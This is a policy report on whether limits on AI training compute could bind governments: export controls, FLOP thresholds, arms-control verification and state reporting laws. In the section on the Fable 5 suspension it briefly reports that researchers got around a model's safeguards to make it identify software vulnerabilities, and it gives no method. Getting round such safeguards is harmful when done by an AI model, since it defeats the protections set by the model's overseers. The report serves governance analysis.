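# Can limits on AI computing power bind governments as well as companies? Existing rules, arms-control precedents and proposed verification

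## What a compute limit is, and what it would mean for one to bind governments

A compute limit is a rule that ties a duty or a ban to large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence. "Compute" means both the amount of calculation and the chips that supply it. Some limits are already law. The United States restricts which AI chips companies may sell to China, and the European Union and some US states make developers report on their largest training runs, in which they build a model by adjusting its internal numbers on large amounts of data. Researchers have proposed stricter limits, including a treaty that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute.

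Governments write the rules that limit compute. They also want powerful AI for their own armies and intelligence services, and under a treaty they would be checking each other's compliance. A limit that works well on a company may therefore do very little to constrain a government.

### Why chips are the thing to regulate

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms for almost nothing, but someone has to make, ship, house and power chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons why compute is a promising place to check what developers do. Frontier models, the most capable ones, need a great deal of compute, large clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to provide chips, inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few companies have enough chips to develop them.

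The supply chain is even more concentrated. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Three firms make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. A frontier project takes tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, and Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022. The main exception is Huawei, which accounted for only roughly 6% of chips in 2025 but builds them through a separate supply chain in China, the country that any serious limit would most need to include.

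Compute is also only a stand-in for capability, which is what people worry about. Better algorithms and data keep raising what a model of a given size can do, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A fixed limit therefore allows more capable models every year unless someone lowers it, so it matters a good deal who has the power to do that.

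### The arithmetic of a threshold

The size of a training run is a total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Four quantities determine it:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

The third factor is there because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, about what an H100 manages in 16-bit arithmetic, and suppose they achieve 40% of it. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They reach 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days, 10^25 in 29 days and 10^26 in 289 days. Changing only the number of chips gives:

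| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The largest estimated run so far, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data, a research publisher that charts Epoch AI's database. The 10,000 chips in the example would need more than seven years to do that much computing. Finishing in 100 days would take about 270,000 chips. At Epoch AI's figure of around 1,000 watts per chip, they would draw 270 megawatts, excluding cooling, which would be hard to hide.

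The top row of the table is more troubling because it shows that a thousand chips, a very small cluster by current standards, pass 10^24 FLOP in a month. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs above 10^22. A smaller hidden site is enough to break a lower limit, and a state has better places to hide a thousand chips than a company does.

An inspector also needs values for all four factors. Counting chips and reading their specifications is fairly easy, but the share of peak and the running time are in the operator's own records. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips. Numerical precision complicates the calculation further, because halving it roughly doubles a chip's speed. The database behind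 Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts every operation as one FLOP whatever its precision, and the drafters of a limit would have to decide whether to do the same.

When a developer does not publish how much computing power it used to train a model, Epoch AI's researchers try to estimate it from the hardware and how long it ran. Even so, about half the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Those are commercial products from companies that want attention, and outsiders would have far less information about a military model.

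### Three meanings of symmetry

A symmetric limit subjects governments, including those that wrote it, to the same ceiling, inspections and consequences as companies. People who call for one may have any of three relationships in mind, and a rule can be symmetric in one but not in another.

A government can regulate companies' computing without binding itself. For example, a law can require every private laboratory to report its large computing runs but exempt the defence ministry. Governments usually do this through a national-security exclusion, a clause that exempts military, intelligence or other security work from a rule or an inspection.

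Whether a limit binds governments is a separate question from whether it treats rival states equally. The United States and China could agree to set the same limits on their companies and leave both militaries unrestricted. Neither country would have an advantage on paper, and neither government would have given up anything it wanted for itself. A state could also bind its own military while its rival did nothing.

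Two parties can also be unequal under the same limit if one of them has the power to make exceptions, by issuing licences, granting waivers or changing the threshold. This kind of inequality is easy to miss because the text of the rule can appear to treat both parties equally. It is also the hardest to remove, because better algorithms will make the threshold obsolete and somebody has to be able to change it.

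### No exceptions, or an exception for us

The best-known demand for a limit that binds everyone came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Scher and colleagues work. His 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for an "indefinite and worldwide" halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted a ceiling on training compute that falls over the years to offset more efficient algorithms. He wanted to exempt systems that work only on biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters. If the policy began in the United States, he wrote, China would have to see that America was not seeking an advantage.

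The demand follows from Yudkowsky's view that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. If he is right, a limit that exempted the army would leave that danger in place. Scher and colleagues reason the same way when they say that a halt has to cover all relevant companies and governments.

On the opposing view, what matters is who gets the technology first, and a state must keep for itself what it denies to others. Scher and colleagues describe this strategy as racing ahead while slowing opponents, and trace it to 2024 writings by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, takes a milder position. It argues that because AI chips are scarce, the United States has both more leverage and more reason to direct each one to its most valuable use, and it includes exports to China among the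 things to reconsider. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues more generally that meaningful arms control is impossible because America wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to upset it.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor their large training runs. Both might want it if neither expected a small lead to last. But if a big enough lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the country in front has no reason to sign. The disagreement with Yudkowsky is then about whether the winner of the race could control the result. People who think it could will see a limit that applies equally to everyone as giving up a lead, while people who think nobody could will see an exemption for governments as the most dangerous clause in the agreement.

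### Who holds the compute now

Private companies hold most AI computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts 2026 spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2% of US GDP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had computing power equal to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

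Chip owners and users differ, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The five add up to about 6 million, while Google's quarter share implies a world total near 20 million. Most AI chips are therefore used for something other than frontier development, as Epoch AI also concludes, and inspectors looking for a secret training run would have to consider those chips too.

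Of the AI compute added since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies own just over 5%, but the ownership data leave out smuggled chips, which may be numerous. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Outside estimates of a rival's compute are typically this uncertain. All these figures will quickly become outdated, because the capacity the industry adds each quarter doubles about every nine months.

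Government holdings of AI computing power are the hardest to determine. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of computing capacity in large AI clusters rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, which leaves about a fifth for all public bodies, including universities and national laboratories. The ownership data do not list governments separately, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that its "China" category does not mean ownership by the Chinese state. No publicly available data show how much computing power any military holds.

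A compute limit that binds governments might not mean much, because a government can use frontier AI without owning any chips. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A ministry can buy access to a finished model, pay a company to adapt one, or rent the same data centres that the laboratories rent. A limit on government-owned clusters would cover none of this. A limit on companies that excludes security work might not cover it either, if the exclusion applies to a contractor's training run because a government ordered it.

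### Why states refuse inspections that would help them

Two rival governments that wanted a symmetric limit would still have to prove to each other that they were keeping it, and many arms-control deals have failed at this point. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom make such deals, when arms races are expensive and both sides would usually be better off agreeing on the likely outcome and saving the money. Fear of cheating alone doesn't seem to explain this, because a state can always remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

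Their answer comes from a model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. In each period the first can spend k on a secret programme, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the watcher still detects it with probability τ. Let S be what the two save by having a deal, G the first state's gain from becoming armed compared with its position after punishment, and δ the weight it puts on the next period. A deal can deter cheating if

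δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

To deter cheating, the expected penalty must outweigh the expected profit. The expected penalty is the most the watcher can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that cheating comes to light, either because it succeeds or because the watcher catches it. The faster a secret effort can succeed and the more it would change the balance of power, the better detection has to be. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of detection needed the transparency requirement. If spies and satellites can't provide that level, inspectors have to.

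If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat. But an inspector on a military base also learns where its assets are, how good they are and how to attack them. Past some level of access, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The security requirement is that access not exceed this level. If guarding against cheating takes more access than that, the states make no deal, and both pay for an arms race they would have preferred to avoid.

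Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count from outside, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races they study make up almost 40% of all global arming in two centuries, though that figure does not show how much of this arming the trade-off caused. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics, and Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, would first ask whether adversaries have reason to negotiate at all. Daley concedes as much for AI: "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

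For AI, the minimum access that inspectors need looks high. Satellite images can show a data centre, but inspectors need a closer look to tell whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one to answer requests (inference). The maximum access that a state can accept depends on who runs the site. Coe and Vaynman contrast a state where civilian firms run the relevant sites with one where the military does, and expect inspection to be far more dangerous for the second. The secrets in a commercial data centre are mostly of interest to competitors. The UN board's brief suggests that at a military one, even the location or the amount of compute could reveal something strategic. The same limit might therefore be verifiable for companies but unacceptable to the governments that signed it. Better technology may not solve this. Daley notes that improved AI analysis helps inspectors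 catch violations but also helps them infer other information from the same records.

### Four questions for any limit

Whether a rule or treaty binds the government behind it depends on details beyond the stated limit. Asking the same four questions reveals those details for an export control, a nuclear inspection or a mechanism inside a chip.

1. Who is bound? This covers contractors and military laboratories as well as companies, and it includes whoever can grant an exception.
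2. Who inspects? A ministry that checks its own army is in a different position from a rival's inspectors or an international body.
3. What may the inspected party withhold? Some secrecy may be the price of any agreement, and enough of it leaves room for a forbidden training run.
4. What follows a breach? A company can face fines or lose its supply of chips. For a powerful state there may be no court and no supplier able to do the same.

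## US export controls on AI chips

US export controls have the longest record of any compute limit, and their main target is China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips companies need a licence to export and who gets one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS this authority and lets it change the rules without publishing a draft or asking for comments. BIS has changed them often since 2022, sometimes to tighten them and sometimes to allow sales.

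### Which chips and which buyers

A chip falls under the controls if it is fast enough. BIS scores chips by total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Multiplying by the number of bits gives a chip about the same score whichever numerical precision it uses. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores around 16,000. The strictest category starts at 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance relative to their area. The score describes a single chip, so a buyer can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them.

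The seller applies for the licence, and so does anyone who later ships the chip on from another country. Since November 2023, companies have needed a licence to supply these chips to any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even for use elsewhere (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). A later rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS replied in May 2026 that it did, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

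Almost none of these controls affect the US government. A chip that stays in the country is not an export, so the Pentagon can buy as many as it can afford and train any model on them. An agency can send chips to its own staff or bases abroad under a standing licence exception for US government bodies, which BIS kept open for AI chips in 2022 when it closed most others. The controls limit what American companies can sell, but not how much compute they can use at home.

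### From denial to conditional sales

BIS introduced the controls in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation, according to Gupta and Reddie's *The LLM Mirage* (2026). A year later it closed several loopholes, and press reports predicted at least one update a year, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* noted.

The Biden administration issued the most ambitious version, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in January 2025. The rule required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world. It also controlled the weights of closed AI models (the numbers that make up a finished model), according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Trusted allies were to get easy access, most other countries would have quotas, and rivals would be denied.

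On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would withdraw the rule. Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was a rule. BIS did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule until late 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). Until then, BIS kept the worldwide limits in its regulations but declined to enforce them.

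The administration also began to make exceptions for China. Nvidia had designed a slower chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip that matches the H100's processing speed and has faster memory. The government earns money from those sales too. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that BIS requires the chips to be tested in an American laboratory before they go to China, so chips made in Taiwan would presumably incur a 25% import tariff when they enter the United States.

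The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for a licence. BIS applies a presumption of denial to most controlled chips bound for China, but since January 2026 it has considered applications case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and has memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. It must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and describe how the buyer will screen its own customers.

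One condition comes close to a ceiling on a country's compute. A seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If it has shipped a million H200s to US customers, it may ship up to half a million to China and Macau, and this cap rises with US shipments. BIS wants the conditions to ensure that the buyer's country does not overtake the United States in advanced computing. Unlike a symmetric limit, which would set the same ceiling for both countries, this condition leaves the American total unlimited.

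### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them from a data centre in another country. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, offered Chinese customers the use of chips in Southeast Asia. On 19 November a new rule extended the licence requirement to chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

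Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies have 90 days to obtain the new licences and must check who owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters, although exporters must report those sales. Within Malaysia, a supplier therefore needs a licence to sell these chips to a local firm but not to a qualifying firm with American headquarters.

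### Checking buyers and punishing sellers

BIS checks compliance, and much of that work relies on paperwork. For an H200 sale, an independent laboratory tests a sample of the chips before they leave the United States. After that, BIS depends heavily on the exporter's certifications and the buyer's screening of its customers, though it reserves the right to confirm the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. Location checks built into chips, a proposal covered in a later section, could give BIS more information.

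A Chinese company that wants to buy H200s must let a rival government know who will use them remotely and how it secures the site. Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control predicts trouble with such disclosure because the inspecting side learns things it could exploit. No American company or agency gives China any information in return, and no international body receives data on American compute.

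Sellers who break the rules can go to prison. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case over at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, in which a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, that is about 4,700 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has more recently estimated that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about 1,000 watts each, that would be 1.5 million chips, or fewer if the figure includes cooling. The two estimates are hard to compare because chip generations differ, but both imply very large-scale smuggling.

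These numbers suggest that a low training cap would be hard to enforce. A thousand chips could exceed Scher and colleagues' proposed cap in a month, and even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 chips, is 290 times that many. All of those chips got past US export controls, even though one company designs most AI chips.

Investigations can also stall or become political. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. House Democrats have asked for records on whether officials mishandled a diversion investigation involving Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

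If BIS wants to depart from the controls, it can license a sale, stop enforcing a rule or write a new one. Other branches of the American government can object, and companies can sue. Tang describes a Senate proposal that would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. In December 2022, China requested consultations over the chip controls at the World Trade Organization, the first step in a dispute there, but the United States maintains that the WTO cannot review national-security measures.

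### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers on finished AI models, and some government analysts lost the use of a tool for two weeks as a result. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, and only selected cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then got around some of Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities.

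On 12 June Commerce ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours. On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, according to a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026).

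Anthropic disputes that the bypass was serious. The company says its testers found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model they tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Commerce's original letter gave no details of its concern.

The order rested on two legal provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence where an export risks helping military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the action unprecedented. Commerce had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. A provision about particular countries also seems a poor basis for excluding all foreigners, including Canadians. In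 three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, BIS had also said that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country only if it releases the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough answers. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version that runs on their computers, and the regulations don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay's objection looks strong, since the House had passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS didn't already have it. An Anthropic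 customer sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the order.

Federal agencies lost some of their access to Anthropic's models. Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026) notes that the order did not require Anthropic to cut off American users. Even so, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of Defense One's sources thought the agency could still use earlier versions under existing arrangements, and experts told Breaking Defense they believed the NSA's preview version of Mythos was unaffected. The 26 June letter then restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Ordinary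 users of Fable did not regain access until July.

An export control briefly restricted the government that imposed it, but only as a side effect of how one company had to comply. The officials who caused the problem could also fix it, and they put agencies on the first list. A presidential memorandum from earlier that month similarly told agencies to end contracts with uncooperative AI companies but allowed waivers where national security required them. Anthropic had no such option and shut down its newest product the same evening.

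### The argument over a one-sided limit

Supporters of the controls do not regard their one-sidedness as a flaw, because if advanced AI could decide a war, a state has good reason to keep chips from its rival and no reason to ration its own. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the AI industry must slow itself down. He also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The two requests are compatible if a country with a large lead can slow down without being overtaken.

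Controls also give Washington something to trade. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. In exchange, China agreed to suspend its new controls on rare earths, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes. BIS has since extended the suspension to January 2027. The deal shows that Beijing will make concessions for relief from export controls, though China also had leverage, and the United States used this concession to secure minerals. The later section on US-China talks covers whether chip supply could be traded for an AI treaty.

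China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan observes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as though it were White House policy. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, interviewed three researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, thought Amodei contradicted himself by accepting that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so its chief executive has a commercial interest in restricting them. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

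Xiang's objection is the most important one for a compute treaty. Amodei could answer that a lead makes a slowdown safe, but that argument works only for the country that is ahead. To Beijing, a slowdown that begins with fewer chips for China looks much like a US plan to stay ahead. BIS encouraged that reading by opening its January 2026 rule with the need to maintain US "technological superiority".

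The controls also give China a reason to end its reliance on American chips. Huawei's share of the market is still small, so China is far from doing that, but every chip Huawei adds reduces what Washington can later withhold or offer. Gupta and Reddie doubt that the controls deny China as much as their supporters think. They cite two capable Chinese models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, that developers trained on chips the rules allowed, and the small models that Ukraine's army runs on hardware about 14 times less powerful than an H200. The Ukrainian example is stronger, because BIS can tighten a threshold for large chips but cannot realistically control every small one. It shows that much military AI will never come near a limit on large clusters, though those clusters may still matter.

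Gupta and Reddie also argue that because officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, they could renegotiate the thresholds whenever industrial priorities changed. The H200 decision fits this argument well, but the November 2026 rule fits it less well because the industry lost business as a result. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud deals that companies have delayed or cancelled since BIS issued the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The same administration made both decisions within a year, so a Chinese negotiator would have little reason to assume that either will last.

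## Laws that make developers report large training runs

Export controls don't restrict what an American company trains at home. Reporting laws do apply at home, but none of them caps the size of a training run. They require a developer that trains a model with more than a set number of FLOP to disclose certain information about it to officials or the public. Reporting is about the lightest duty that a compute threshold can trigger, so it is a good test of whether governments will accept any duty at all. So far, governments have exempted themselves from nearly all of these requirements.

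### The federal duty that came and went

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. Companies had to report on any model they trained or planned to train with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to declare any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the export controls, proposed a rule that would have made companies report every quarter on the runs and clusters they planned for the next six months.

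The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No American law since then has required developers to tell the government about a large training run before it begins, which is the requirement that matters most for a compute limit.

France's AI Commission thought even this mild order would reinforce American dominance by slowing AI development abroad, according to *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024). The commission may have been thinking of the order's requirement that cloud providers identify their foreign customers, since the training reports came from American companies.

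### Europe's lower threshold

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model roughly as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own products (quoted in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). If training such a model takes more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", though the provider can argue otherwise.

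The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan runs of this size well ahead, so the Commission should often receive notice before training ends. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep a record of the compute used, which the Commission's AI Office can ask to see. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026.

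Schwab and colleagues reviewed twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. For the largest models, the EU is therefore regulating foreign companies. By the estimates used in the study, neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

### Three state laws

Three American states have partly filled the gap in federal rules. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) came into force in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, when Illinois's SB 315 also begins to apply in stages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and three months later signed amendments that reduced its penalties and brought it closer to California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). All three laws set the threshold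 at 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Measure | Who reports | When | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Companies training above 10^26 operations | Before and during training; quarterly under the proposed rule | Commerce Department | $10,000 and a year in prison |
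| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that they will | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | At release; within 15 days of an incident; large developers also report on internal use, normally every three months | The public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
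| New York RAISE Act | As in California | At release; within 72 hours of an incident | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | At release; within 72 hours of an incident; large developers also report quarterly and have a yearly audit from 2028 | The public; the state's emergency agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

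SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, and any later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but the developer doesn't have to file anything at that point. It must publish a report when it releases the model, with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and a large developer must add its risk assessments. The report doesn't have to include how much compute the run used. Large developers must also send California summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A company could therefore train a model for six months and not tell the state about it until it put the model to use.

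The fines are small compared with the cost of a large run. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while 100,000 H100 chips cost $3.4 billion at their launch price. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company with a big enough model has duties but faces no fine for ignoring them. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, although the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Californian employees can sue a developer that punishes them for whistleblowing.

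From 2028, Illinois will also require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether it has substantially complied with the state's law. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer can require the auditor to work on site and forbid copying or note-taking. Countries that accept weapons inspectors ask for similar restrictions, known as managed access. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The audit report doesn't have to include any check of the developer's FLOP count.

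Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls these audits the biggest difference between Illinois's law and those of the other two states. It also lists monthly updates to whistleblowers as an Illinois addition, but SB 53 already requires them.

The sponsors of these laws want more than the laws require. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on AI laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing development that third parties could verify. The sponsors expected the technology to advance faster than governments could act. They addressed the laboratories and did not mention models that governments might train.

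### Washington in 2026

The federal government returned to the subject on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give it access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design the system, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models, so the clause offered developers less protection than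 they might have assumed.

In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. One of the draft's two sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would also override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress has passed none of these proposals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to publish and follow safety frameworks, and predicts that a federal bill will borrow from state laws.

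The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations and lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise it but not lower it. Scher and colleagues' point about improving algorithms is a reason to lower it.

### The words that leave governments out

The EU AI Act's definition of a provider includes any "public authority, agency or other body", so a ministry that put a model on the market would have the same duties as a company. But Article 2 excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who does the work, and does not affect member states' national-security powers. (The nuclear powers kept a comparable exclusion when they accepted inspections.) The Act still applies if an army's supplier also offers the same system for civilian use.

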